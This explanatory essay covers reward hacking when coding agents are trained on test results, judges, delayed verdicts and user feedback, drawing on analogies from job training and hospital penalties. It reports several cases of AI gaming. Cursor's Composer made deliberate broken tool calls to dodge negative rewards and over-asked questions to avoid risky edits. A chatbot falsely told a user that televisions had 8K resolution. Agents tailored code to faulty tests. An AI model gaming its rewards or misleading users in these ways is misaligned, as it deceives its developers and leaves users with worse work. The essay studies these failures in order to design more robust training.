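A judge's error rate can also change once an agent trains on its scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score J as

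J = r + B + ε

Here r is the true quality of the work, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random error. The biases may include a preference for long answers, for flattery or for work that claims to be correct. Suppose a judge gives the full rule 8 points for quality and no bias points. It gives the one-year rule 5 points for quality and 4 more for a confident comment that the code "handles all dates correctly", so the one-year rule wins by 9 to 8. Training then makes such comments more common because they raise the score.

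*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar problem with web pages. When a judge scored pages from their source code and fixed screenshots, models in training wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. The Qwen Team then used a judge that clicked buttons and filled in forms in a browser. Output length stayed stable and test scores were higher. Scoring what a page does made it harder to earn credit for code that only looked impressive.

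Judges that can run programs make other mistakes. When the Qwen Team used agents to grade whole programs, some read the code without running it. Others fixed faults in the work before grading it or made excuses for failing tests. Judged by the original projects' tests, the agent picked the best program from a small set 57.9% of the time. Better instructions raised this to 67.4%, but a longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

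A developer may overestimate a judge's accuracy by testing it on too few examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge exactly matched human labels on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Agreement between judges can also mislead. The two language models that *BAITBENCH* (2026) used to detect reward hacking agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but in a small comparison with human labels, each was right in only 19 of 25 cases. The sample focused on cases of disagreement, so it probably understates the models' usual accuracy, but it does show that a second model's judgment is weak confirmation of the first's.

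### Stricter tests and correct work

Adding tests can avoid some of these problems, because a test applies the same rule every time. But the rule may be unfair. If the shop asks for a delivery date and the hidden test accepts only "Friday 9 October", a function that returns "2026-10-09" will fail even though the date is right.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found many such faults in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a more realistic successor to SWE-bench Verified. In the audit, published in July 2026, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that around 30% of the tasks were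 broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some tests required details of the code that the instructions never mentioned, and others enforced requirements that an agent could not reasonably have guessed. Some instructions suggested the wrong behaviour. Each of these faults could make correct or sensible work fail. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A benchmark can therefore be both too strict and too lenient, and the experts may disagree about which tasks have which fault.

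The pass rates also suggest that models can pass unfair tests. The engineers counted 65.9% of the tasks as sound, but the best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. That is more than the 9.4% with low coverage. Some models may have guessed the missing details or remembered the original code from their training data. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), an online discussion that includes a separate audit of the full benchmark, raises the same possibility. That audit found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests, some of which required the exact names used in the original repair.

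Even careful screening leaves some unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. Of these, 35.5% (about 49 problems, or roughly a tenth of the full benchmark) had tests that were too strict about how the code was written. In METR's own review, the tests had rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 problems. But METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI had chosen problems on which unfair tests were especially likely.

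An unfair test can remove an agent's incentive to do honest work during training. If strict tests wrongly reject the shop's full rule 60% of the time, submitting that rule earns 20 × 0.4 − 10 = −2 points on average, so the agent would score higher by handing in nothing. It would score higher still by finding out what the tests expect and supplying that, as agents in *EvilGenie* sometimes did when the tests were faulty.

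## How late a later verdict must come

Even a stricter test on Friday would run before the code fails in January. The shop could instead withhold the agent's 20 points for some weeks and award them only if the date function still works. The wait must be long enough for fragile code to break, but a reward that comes too late may not influence how the agent writes the code.

### How long the shop has to wait

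Most fragile code fails less predictably than the one-year rule, so suppose that the fragile version can break in any week, at a constant rate of 0.1, because customers keep placing kinds of order that the agent didn't allow for. The probability that it still works after D weeks is e^(−0.1D), which is 90% after one week, 67% after four and 37% after ten. The durable version never breaks. With the same costs as before, the average payoffs are

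durable: 20 − 10

fragile: 20e^(−0.1D) − 4

The durable version is at least as good when

20(1 − e^(−0.1D)) ≥ 6

The left side is the reward the agent expects to lose through breakage, and the right side is the effort it saves. The condition holds once the fragile version's chance of survival falls to 70%, after about 3.6 weeks.

A bigger reward helps here, unlike with a single check on Friday, because the fragile version may lose it. A reward of 40 points cuts the necessary delay to 1.6 weeks.

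So far the agent has valued points in four weeks' time as highly as points today. If each week of delay multiplies their value by δ, the condition becomes

20 × δ^D × (1 − e^(−0.1D)) ≥ 6

The table shows the left side for three values of δ. The delay works only where the figure is at least 6.

| Delay | δ = 1 | δ = 0.97 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 4 weeks | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
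| 7 weeks | 10.1 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| 14 weeks | 15.1 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| 26 weeks | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.2 |

An agent with δ = 0.97 needs a delay of about 4.2 weeks, but a delay of more than about 23 weeks is too long. Beyond that, 20 points are worth less than 10 to the agent today. That doesn't cover the effort of writing the durable version, so the agent would do better to hand in nothing.

With δ = 0.9, no delay is long enough. Waiting makes the fragile version more likely to break, but it also shrinks the reward the agent would lose. The expected loss peaks at 4.8 points after 6.7 weeks and then declines.

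The shop can still succeed by putting more points at stake. A reward of 25 points is just enough if the verdict comes after 6.7 weeks, and a reward of 40 is just enough if it comes after 2.1 weeks. The shop could also award the usual 20 points on Friday and deduct 25 if the code breaks within 6.7 weeks. The deduction deters fragile work exactly as well as the delayed reward of 25, but the durable version is worth 10 points to the agent instead of 2.4, because its reward arrives at once.

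Impatience matters here because the agent puts in effort now and gets the reward later. It stops mattering if the reward depends only on passing, with no deduction for effort. In the earlier example, the agent got the full rule working in 60% of its attempts and the one-year rule in 90%. If fragile code that passes on Friday then breaks at a rate of 0.1 a week, the durable version is the better choice when 0.6 ≥ 0.9e^(−0.1D), or after about 4.1 weeks. The size of the reward and δ multiply both sides equally, so neither changes this threshold.

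All these answers depend on the breakage rate. If Friday falls in early October, the one-year rule still passes whether the later verdict comes after 4.2 weeks or in mid-December.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

Economists have studied the same choice in setting workers' pay. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019) consider a worker who acts once, unseen by the employer, and whose action has effects that appear only gradually. For example, a loan officer decides whether to check a borrower carefully, and the employer learns about that decision over time, as the borrower repays or defaults.

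Their measure of what the employer has learned by time t compares how likely the record would be under low and high effort. When the best possible record is "no failure so far", the measure is

I(t) = 1 − S(t | low effort) / S(t | high effort)

where S is the probability of no failure up to time t. It is 0 if careless work would have survived just as often, and 1 if only careful work could have survived. For the shop, I(t) is 1 − e^(−0.1t), the same term as in the condition above.

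Hoffmann and colleagues prove that I(t) can never fall, since an employer with a longer record is free to ignore the new part. The price of waiting is that the worker is less patient than the employer, so a later payment has to be larger. If Δr is the difference between their discount rates, and the employer only wants to keep down the pay needed to secure high effort, the best date is the one that maximises

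e^(−Δr t) × I(t)

The employer should keep waiting while I(t) grows by a larger percentage per week than the cost of delay. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the cheapest contract pays only for the record that most strongly indicates effort. It needs at most two payment dates, and the second only when information arrives unevenly.

With a perfectly patient shop and an agent with δ = 0.9, the formula gives a wait of 6.7 weeks and a reward of 24.9 points, as before. With δ = 0.97, the shop must also make sure that the durable version is worth writing at all. The reward must therefore be worth 10 points to the agent today, and choosing the fragile version must reduce that expected value by 6 points. This requires waiting 9.2 weeks, until the fragile version's chance of survival falls to 40%, and offering 13.2 points. A verdict after 4.2 weeks would get the shop the same durable code for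 a reward of 20 points, so waiting five more weeks reduces the reward by almost 7 points.

The reasoning about information applies to a trained model as well as to a loan officer, because it concerns only what can be learned from the record. But it applies to the whole record, whereas a verdict only on whether the code still works can become less useful with time. Suppose the durable version also breaks, at a rate of 0.05 a week, for reasons such as the carrier starting Saturday deliveries. The difference between the two survival rates is then greatest after 13.9 weeks, when half the durable versions and a quarter of the fragile ones still work. Even then, only 5 points are at stake, so even a perfectly patient agent would write the fragile version. If the durable version breaks at a rate of 0.02, a delay of five weeks is enough for such an agent to write the durable version. The shop could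 do better by finding out why each version failed and excusing the failures that careful work would not have prevented.

The theory's account of impatience fits a trained model less well than a human worker. An employer has to take a worker's impatience as given, but a developer chooses the discount factor used in training and could set it to 1. The developer would then have to wait weeks for each attempt's grade. A worker can also read the contract and respond to it on the first day, whereas a model in training responds only to verdicts it has already received, unless it has learned to reason about its grader.

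Other differences make the developer's job easier. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that pay can never fall below zero, as with most employees, which rules out the 25-point deduction. A developer can subtract as many points as necessary. Awarding points also costs the developer no money, so the saving from a longer wait is worth little. Only the size of the reward relative to any charge for effort matters, so raising both in proportion would change nothing.

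*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) analyses proposals to make banks defer bonuses. The worker in the paper has two tasks, winning business, which has immediately visible results, and diligence, whose quality emerges only over time. A coding agent that must pass tests and write lasting code is in much the same position.

Both the theory and the shop's calculation assume that nobody can influence the record once the work is done, so the loan officer cannot call her borrowers and help them through the month before her bonus. In American job training, the people being judged could do something very similar.

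### Three more months in job training

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres in the United States trained disadvantaged people for work. Centres that beat their targets received extra money, which averaged about 7% of a centre's budget in 1987 (Courty and Marschke, 2011, *The JTPA Incentive System*). The law aimed to raise what trainees could earn, ideally for the rest of their lives. Measuring that properly is slow and expensive. An experiment at 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. The Department of Labor therefore began with a quick measure, the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left.

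The centres had some control over which day that was. An earlier programme had let them close cases whenever they liked, and some cases stayed open for two or three years after the last contact with the trainee (Courty and Marschke, 2003, *Making Government Accountable*). The 1982 programme required centres to close a case after 90 days without training. Within that limit, they usually closed the cases of employed trainees as soon as training ended, and kept the others open until the day the trainee started a job or the 90 days ran out. If centres had been required to report on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been about 20% lower.

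Some of that 20% was real, because people did find jobs in those weeks. But the centres' behaviour at the end of the financial year is harder to explain innocently. Centres well above their target, or too far below to reach it, tended to close the cases of unemployed trainees at once, while centres just above it tended to hold them over until the following year. The centres that gamed the timing most also achieved the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. Courty and Marschke (2004) conclude in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* that the practice harmed the programme's real goal.

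In 1988 the department began to phase in measures taken 13 weeks after a trainee left, and after 1992 it used only these to judge results. The change should have made it harder for a centre to benefit from a trainee happening to have a job on the day of measurement, especially since one of the new measures counted how many of the 13 weeks the trainee had worked. It also gave centres a reason to teach skills that would help people keep their jobs.

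In early 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at 13 of the 16 centres in the experiment. Nine of the eleven who answered the relevant questions said that staff had begun to monitor trainees until the 13 weeks were up. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances during that time. Staff also pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month, and helped trainees who lost their jobs look for new ones. Every manager reported that their centre offered trainees no more help after the third month and did not contact them again.

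Some of this help may have done lasting good, since a person who gets through her first three months may well stay for years. The survey was small and relied mostly on memory. But the help ended abruptly, which suggests the centres were working towards the new date, much as they had worked towards the old one.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used the experiment to check whether the later measures came closer to the programme's real effects. Applicants were randomly assigned either to be offered training or to be shut out for 18 months, so differences in later earnings and employment between the two showed the programme's effect. The researchers formed 43 overlapping groups of adults by characteristics such as age, education and work history. They compared each group's average score on the short-term measures with the programme's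 effect on that group over 18 and 30 months.

The measures predicted very little. For women, 15 of the 16 relationships were negative, meaning that groups with better scores tended to benefit less, but most were too weak to distinguish from chance. The strongest relationship overall was also negative and explained only 12.5% of the variation. Four of six earlier studies on similar questions reached much the same conclusion.

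Heckman and colleagues write that measuring three months after exit instead of at exit usually weakened the link and nearly always reduced the share of variation explained, but in their table the share fell in only 10 of 16 comparisons. For employment, where the two measures differ only in their date, it fell in four and rose in four. Among men, having a job on exit explained 1.0% of the variation in the effect on 30-month earnings, and having a job three months later explained 8.1%. For the effect on 30-month employment, the share fell from 7.2% to 0.3%.

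The later date therefore brought no consistent improvement. The links are weak partly because the groups were too small to estimate the programme's effects precisely, and with that much noise even an excellent measure would have looked poor. The researchers also note that they cannot tell from their analysis whether the targets made staff work harder.

Three extra months might not help for a more basic reason. Both measures counted people who had jobs, whether or not the training had helped them find work. A centre could score well at any date by admitting people who would have found jobs anyway. Similarly, code that nobody uses will pass a check whether it comes after four weeks or forty.

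### Thirty days after leaving hospital

American hospitals also face a fixed window. Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which the government announced in 2010, hospitals lose money if too many patients return within 30 days of going home. The penalties began in October 2012, at first for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital can lower its readmission rate by treating patients better and following up with them at home, or by turning away someone who needs a bed and might die without it.

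*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) examined about 9 million hospital stays by older patients between 2006 and 2014. The readmission rate fell from 18.9% to 16.0% after heart attacks, from 23.0% to 21.4% after heart failure and from 17.4% to 16.5% after pneumonia.

Over the same years, the share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of leaving hospital rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. The dispute is about whether the programme contributed to this rise. Khera and colleagues found no evidence that it did. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the death rate had been climbing since 2007, three years before the announcement. It rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement, 0.010 between the announcement and the first penalties, and 0.006 after that.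 Neither change in pace was statistically significant, and they found no significant change for heart attacks or pneumonia either.

*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compares actual death rates during the penalty period with projected rates. For heart failure, the actual rate was 0.67 percentage points higher than projected among white patients (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.98) and 0.30 points higher among black patients, though the difference among black patients could be due to chance. For pneumonia, neither group's rate differed significantly from the projection. A study by de Lancer Julnes and Choi, summarised in the review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, also found that deaths from heart failure rose significantly during the penalty phase while readmissions fell.

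These results conflict less than they seem to. If the faster rise that Khera and colleagues measured after the announcement was real, it would have added about 0.2 points to the heart-failure death rate by the time the penalties began, or 0.45 at the upper end of their interval. Their data are therefore consistent with some harm, though less than the 0.67 points in the other study. Because deaths were already rising, the estimated harm depends heavily on how fast they would have risen without the programme, which nobody observed. A 2023 paper on heart failure in Western Australia describes the debate as ongoing.

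Even if the programme did no harm, the readmission count is flawed because a patient who dies at home on day 12 never returns to hospital, and so is counted the same as one who recovered. The shop could make a similar mistake if it paid its agent after four weeks without complaints. An agent that hid errors by leaving delivery dates blank might attract fewer complaints than one whose code failed openly, so the shop would have to check the dates themselves.

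The hospital figures cannot show whether trouble moved to day 31, because Khera and colleagues followed both deaths and readmissions for only 30 days.

### When the later date becomes the new deadline

A fixed later date becomes the new deadline when the agent can more easily make its work hold up past that date than make it last.

It may be able to do so by looking after the work until the verdict, as the training centres did. Suppose the shop's agent also maintains the date function, and can keep the fragile version running with repairs that lower its score by 1 point a week. If the verdict comes after 3.6 weeks, the fragile version earns 20 − 4 − 3.6 = 12.4 points, and the durable one still earns 10. The shop now has to wait six weeks for the durable version to catch up, or 24 weeks if repairs take off only a quarter of a point a week. An agent that has no access to its code after handing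 it over can't do this.

The agent can still plan for a failure it can foresee. If the shop announces a verdict for January 2027, the agent can add the weekends of 2027 to its one-year rule. Suppose it loses 1 point for each extra year it covers. The two-year rule then earns 20 − 5 = 15 points, more than the durable version, and fails in January 2028. Even an agent that did not mind waiting would keep extending the rule unless the verdict came in January 2032 or later, when covering all the years would lose it at least as many points as writing the full rule. Keeping the date secret would make this planning harder, which is one reason for unannounced inspections.

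A fixed date works much better against failures that the agent can neither foresee nor repair. To get through four weeks of unpredictable orders, the agent has to write code that handles orders in general, and that code will probably still work in week forty. In the first calculation, which covered this situation, a delay of about four weeks was enough unless the agent was very impatient.

The shop can find out which situation it is in by continuing to record failures after it has awarded the agent's points. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose comparing how closely a measure tracks the real goal before and after it starts to affect rewards. If the link weakens, people are probably gaming the measure. Data from a public-sector organisation fitted that pattern. The shop would first record how well survival to week four predicts survival to week forty while the agent's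 points still depend only on Friday's tests. If the prediction gets worse once the points depend on week four, the agent has probably started working to the new date.

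## Training on what happened later, real or simulated

To train an agent on later verdicts, a developer has to match each verdict to the work it applies to, and by the time a verdict arrives, the agent has usually changed. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. At that pace, a verdict given after four weeks would arrive about 134 versions late. By then the agent might have stopped writing one-year rules and started taking some other shortcut that the verdict doesn't cover.

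Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* why Cursor tries to work so fast. The reward is noisy even when it comes from the current version's own work. Training on an older version's work is harder and more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. For example, if users complained in October about missing error messages, training on those complaints in November might push the agent to add more when it already writes too many.

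A later result also has many causes. If a delivery date is wrong in January, the cause may be the agent's code, the carrier's new timetable or a change another programmer made in December. Pan and colleagues point out that even in a benchmark with no outsiders, the result of a later task depends on both its own difficulty and the inherited code, and the two effects can't be separated from a single run. If roughly half of later tasks succeed, a developer would need about 1,250 of them per batch to reliably detect a difference the size of their 5.6-point loss between two separate batches of code. Training can use weaker evidence, because errors partly cancel out over many updates, but it still needs a lot of evidence.

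Even if the developer knows that the agent's code was at fault, they can't tell from the verdict which decision caused the problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that a single run can cover hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad step among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of available tools, and then trains the model to act without the hint more as it does with it. The shop could do the same once somebody had traced January's wrong dates to the line that singles out 3 and 4 January.

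Some outcomes are never observed. If a programmer replaces the date function in November, nobody learns whether it would have failed in January. The agent's developer then has to count it as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple rule for such cases in a tool that suggests code as a person types. If the user doesn't accept a suggestion within 10 seconds, or makes some other edit first, the suggestion counts as rejected. A long but correct suggestion that takes 12 seconds to check therefore counts as rejected, and training will tend to favour code that people can approve at a glance.

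### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor reduces the delay by using its customers' immediate reactions. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's work with the current version of Composer, its coding model. The company turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs tests to check that the new version is not worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version to customers.

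According to Jackson and colleagues, training on real users is attractive because it avoids errors in a simulated user, and developers can simulate a computer much more easily than the person using it. They report that in tests comparing versions of Composer 1.5 among users, the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

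These are the vendor's own figures, and the post doesn't give the number of users, a margin of error, or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. Most users reacted within an hour of receiving an edit, but in the earlier calculation the shop had to wait more than three weeks before durable work became the better choice. The one-year rule would easily last an hour. The figures are therefore some evidence that people preferred the new version, but they show very little about fragile code.

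Cursor expects user feedback to change as its agents take on longer jobs. A user who returns after several hours will give feedback less often, but will judge a complete result instead of one edit. This should make the feedback clearer, though it will still usually come when the agent hands over the work.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score. A person who needs working code will complain, and the complaint can help Cursor find the fault in its reward. But users can only complain about faults they notice in time, and in both of the failures the paper describes, the model avoided bad feedback without doing better work.

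### How Composer avoided bad grades

The first failure involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks and succeeds at 54 of the 60 easy ones and 8 of the 40 hard ones, for a success rate of 62%. If it instead makes a broken call on every hard task, the developer discards those 40 examples, and the recorded success rate rises to 90% (54 out of 60) even though users get eight fewer working results.

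The agent doesn't have to plan any of this. If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, an honest attempt at a hard task with a 20% chance of success earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. The probabilities of the agent's possible actions add up to 1, so as honest attempts become rarer, broken calls become more common, even though no broken call ever earned a point.

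Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, the agent that avoids hard tasks would then score 54%, below the honest agent's 62%. *Li²SAO* (2026), which describes another method of training coding agents, excludes runs that fail before they produce a usable record, for example because the isolated computer environment could not start. Excluding these runs is reasonable as long as the agent cannot cause the fault.

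Composer also learned to game its reward by asking the user to clarify requests. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so asking let it put off risky ones. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns nothing. If there is a 30% chance that the user keeps the edit, making it earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so asking scores higher.

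Some of those questions would have been useful. The shop's agent should have asked about public holidays before promising a delivery on Christmas Day. But Cursor found that a quirk in its reward kept encouraging questions without limit, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. It noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, though it doesn't explain how. One possible fix is a small penalty for each question. If the penalty were 0.1 points in this example, the agent would do better to make the edit whenever the chance of the user keeping it was above 45%. If the penalty were too high, the agent would guess when it ought to ask.

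In general, an agent graded on how much of its work survives can improve its score by doing less work, or by keeping its failures out of the count. The score is a fraction:

survival rate = edits that survive / edits that count

An agent can raise this rate by making better edits, but also by making fewer risky ones.

Still, doing less can be what users want. Cursor also trained Tab, a model that suggests code as people type, on their reactions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users then got about as much accepted code as before with fewer interruptions, and the acceptance rate alone greatly overstates the gain in useful code.

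A developer can give an agent less reason to avoid hard tasks by scoring it against a count that is set before it starts, for example by measuring surviving results per request instead of per edit. But if the agent always avoids hard tasks, users may stop asking for them, and its score per request will recover.

### Learning from the next message

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team trained on a fixed set of past conversations instead of in a continuous cycle. The conversations came from senior software engineers at the company using a coding assistant in their daily work. There were 125,528 sessions, divided into 535,737 rounds, each with one message from a user and everything the assistant did in response.

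The engineers seldom gave an explicit grade, so a language model inferred one from what they wrote next. "No, revert it" is a clear rejection. An engineer who rephrases the same request has probably rejected the last attempt too, and one who moves on to a new requirement has probably accepted it. The model had to quote the engineer's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It also recorded separately whether the engineer's reaction was fair, since people sometimes reject work that follows their instructions exactly.

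Apart from the opening request in each session, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The judge was highly confident in 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones. People complain when something goes wrong and otherwise get on with their work. A one-year rule and a full rule would probably both get a neutral label if they worked all week.

The team then used these labels in training. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate all the recorded work equally. Giving the rejected work slightly less weight, 0.8 instead of 1, raised the average score on three versions of SWE-bench from 41.8% to 44.4%. But a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and a weight of 0 gave 37.2%. The rejected work evidently still contained much worth learning, such as how to find the file that needed changing, even if the change itself was wrong.

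A method called Span-KTO did better. It treats all the assistant's work on one request as a unit, or span, and measures how far training has changed the probability of producing it:

r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

If training doubles the probability, r is log 2, or about 0.69. The method compares r with z, a running average over many spans. It raises r above z for spans users approved and lowers it below z for spans they rejected. Training adjusts the model less once r is far from z, which prevents a few examples from dominating. The model continues to imitate neutral spans in the ordinary way.

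On Aone-bench, the company's private software engineering benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning scored 14.8% and Span-KTO scored 28.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored 54.2% and 59.8%. Both methods used the engineers' conversations, so the comparison suggests that the labels helped, not just the extra examples. An AI judge also rated the Span-KTO model as wasting less effort and communicating better on tasks it failed to solve.

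Outsiders cannot check the largest gain because the benchmark is private. The evidence also covers solving tasks and following instructions, not how long the code lasts. One advantage over Cursor's method is that the set of records was fixed, so the model could not influence which conversations entered it. However, the Qwen Team hopes to create a continuous loop in which new conversations drive the next round of training, which would make avoidance possible again.

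The team considered using the labels to train a reward model, which could grade any number of new attempts. They decided against it because such a model is a fixed approximation of what users want, and a stronger agent would learn to exploit its errors. A simulated outcome is also an approximation, with similar errors that an agent could learn to exploit.

### Rating advice after a simulated purchase

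Simulation could avoid the long wait. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025; peer-reviewed version in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics: ACL 2026*) trained chatbots on ratings given after a simulated outcome. They compared their method with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more common.

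The chatbots advised a user who was shopping, choosing a restaurant or picking an online course. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and rated the chatbot. The user always had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see a table of each option's features, but the user had to ask about them.

In the standard version, the simulated user gave a rating straight after making a choice. In the hindsight version, the rating came after a simulated outcome, such as learning that the new television did not have 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues also scored each choice directly:

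- buying nothing scored 0
- buying something that failed the requirement scored −1
- buying something suitable scored the lowest price of any suitable option, divided by the price paid

If the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 and the user paid $1,250 for another suitable one, the score was 1,000 / 1,250 = 0.8.

One group of chatbots was trained with PPO, the method used to train the diving robot. The table shows the results for shopping. Liang and colleagues rescaled the satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1.

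| Training | Satisfaction | Value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, users' satisfaction rose while the value of their choices fell. The chatbot had learned to make people optimistic. In one conversation it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. The false claim is close to a cosmetic completion, because the advice seemed to meet the request but a table that only the chatbot could see already showed that it didn't.

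Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each. Participants read prepared replies, chose a product and gave a rating from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
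| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is good evidence that people can rate advice highly and regret following it minutes later, and that using hindsight in training can reduce the problem. However, the purchases were imaginary, and the outcome was a single fact already in the table, which is much easier to predict than whether code will still work in January.

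### If the simulator has the same blind spot

Liang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that hindsight helps even if the model being trained simulates the outcomes itself. Their argument compares two ways of estimating how well things will turn out for the user:

foresight = average value over the situations the user believes possible

hindsight = average value over the situations the simulator predicts

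The chatbot can change the first average by changing what the user believes, but nothing it says affects the second if the developer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. The simulator may be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user about the outcome, because the rating comes after the simulated outcome is revealed.

They also prove a result about how far ahead the simulation must look. If each day's reward lies between 0 and 1, and counts γ times as much as the day before, then stopping after N days changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

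γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible difference is 100. Stopping the simulation after 30 days could miss up to 73 of that, and stopping after a year up to 2.5. A long enough simulation therefore gives nearly the same ratings as an unlimited one. But this proof covers only the error from stopping early, not the damage from a simulator that predicts the wrong things.

A simulator's wrong prediction can distort training even if the chatbot's words cannot influence the prediction. Suppose the simulator wrongly treats every television from one brand as having 8K resolution. Simulated buyers of that brand will be pleased, so training will favour chatbots that recommend it. The chatbot's words don't cause the error, but they influence what the user buys, which determines whether the error affects the rating.

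Liang and colleagues tested a simulator built from the chatbot's own model, the much smaller Llama-2-7b. In the shopping task with PPO, training with this simulator worked far better than training on immediate ratings. The value of the users' choices was 0.12, compared with −0.71 for immediate ratings and 0.18 for the larger simulator. But this was an easy test of shared blind spots, because a table listed the facts that decided each outcome, and a model can read facts that it would never have predicted.

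When a model simulates how its own code will behave later, it could easily repeat the mistake it made when writing the code. An agent that doesn't realise the weekdays shift each year will write the one-year rule without suspecting a problem. If it then imagines an order in January 2027, it may well imagine the code giving the right delivery date.

Suppose that out of 100 functions, 50 are durable, 30 are fragile in ways the simulator can detect, and 20 are fragile in ways it cannot. If training keeps only the functions that pass the simulation, 70 remain, of which 20 are fragile. The share of fragile functions falls from 50% to 29%. But the share with faults the simulator cannot detect rises from 20% to 29%, and the simulation records no failures among the 70.

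Code also weakens the assumption that the agent cannot influence the prediction. A simulator can check whether a television has 8K resolution without reading the chatbot's sales pitch, but it has to examine a program to predict how the program will behave. The agent wrote that program, so a confident comment in it could mislead the simulator as easily as a judge.

The shop can avoid this by running the code instead of asking a model what it would do. It could set a computer's clock to January 2027, generate a few thousand orders and compare the results with a calendar. A reassuring comment would then not affect the results. The simulation could still miss failures if the dates, orders and changes are poorly chosen, so somebody other than the agent should choose them. The shop could also test the simulator by comparing some of its verdicts with what really happens in January.

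A simulation run on Friday is still a single-moment check, because it uses only what can be observed that day. It avoids the delay and records an outcome for every attempt, but it can catch only the later failures its designer thought to include.

### Paying for the success of the next change

A more direct way to reward lasting code would be to have an agent make a series of changes to the same program and reward it for each one. Several works from 2026 supply parts of this method. The closest, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), presents a benchmark of 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1, then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. Every step starts from the agent's own code and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Most of the graders also retest earlier behaviour, so a step that breaks it usually gets 0.

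Developers could in principle train an agent on the total reward for such a chain, with one point for each success. Suppose a durable first change passes its own tests 60% of the time and each later change to it succeeds 80% of the time, while the figures for a fragile version are 90% and 50%. Both versions average 1.4 points after one later change, but after two the durable version averages 2.2 and the fragile one 1.9. The number of steps is fixed in advance, so the agent can't improve its total by avoiding hard steps.

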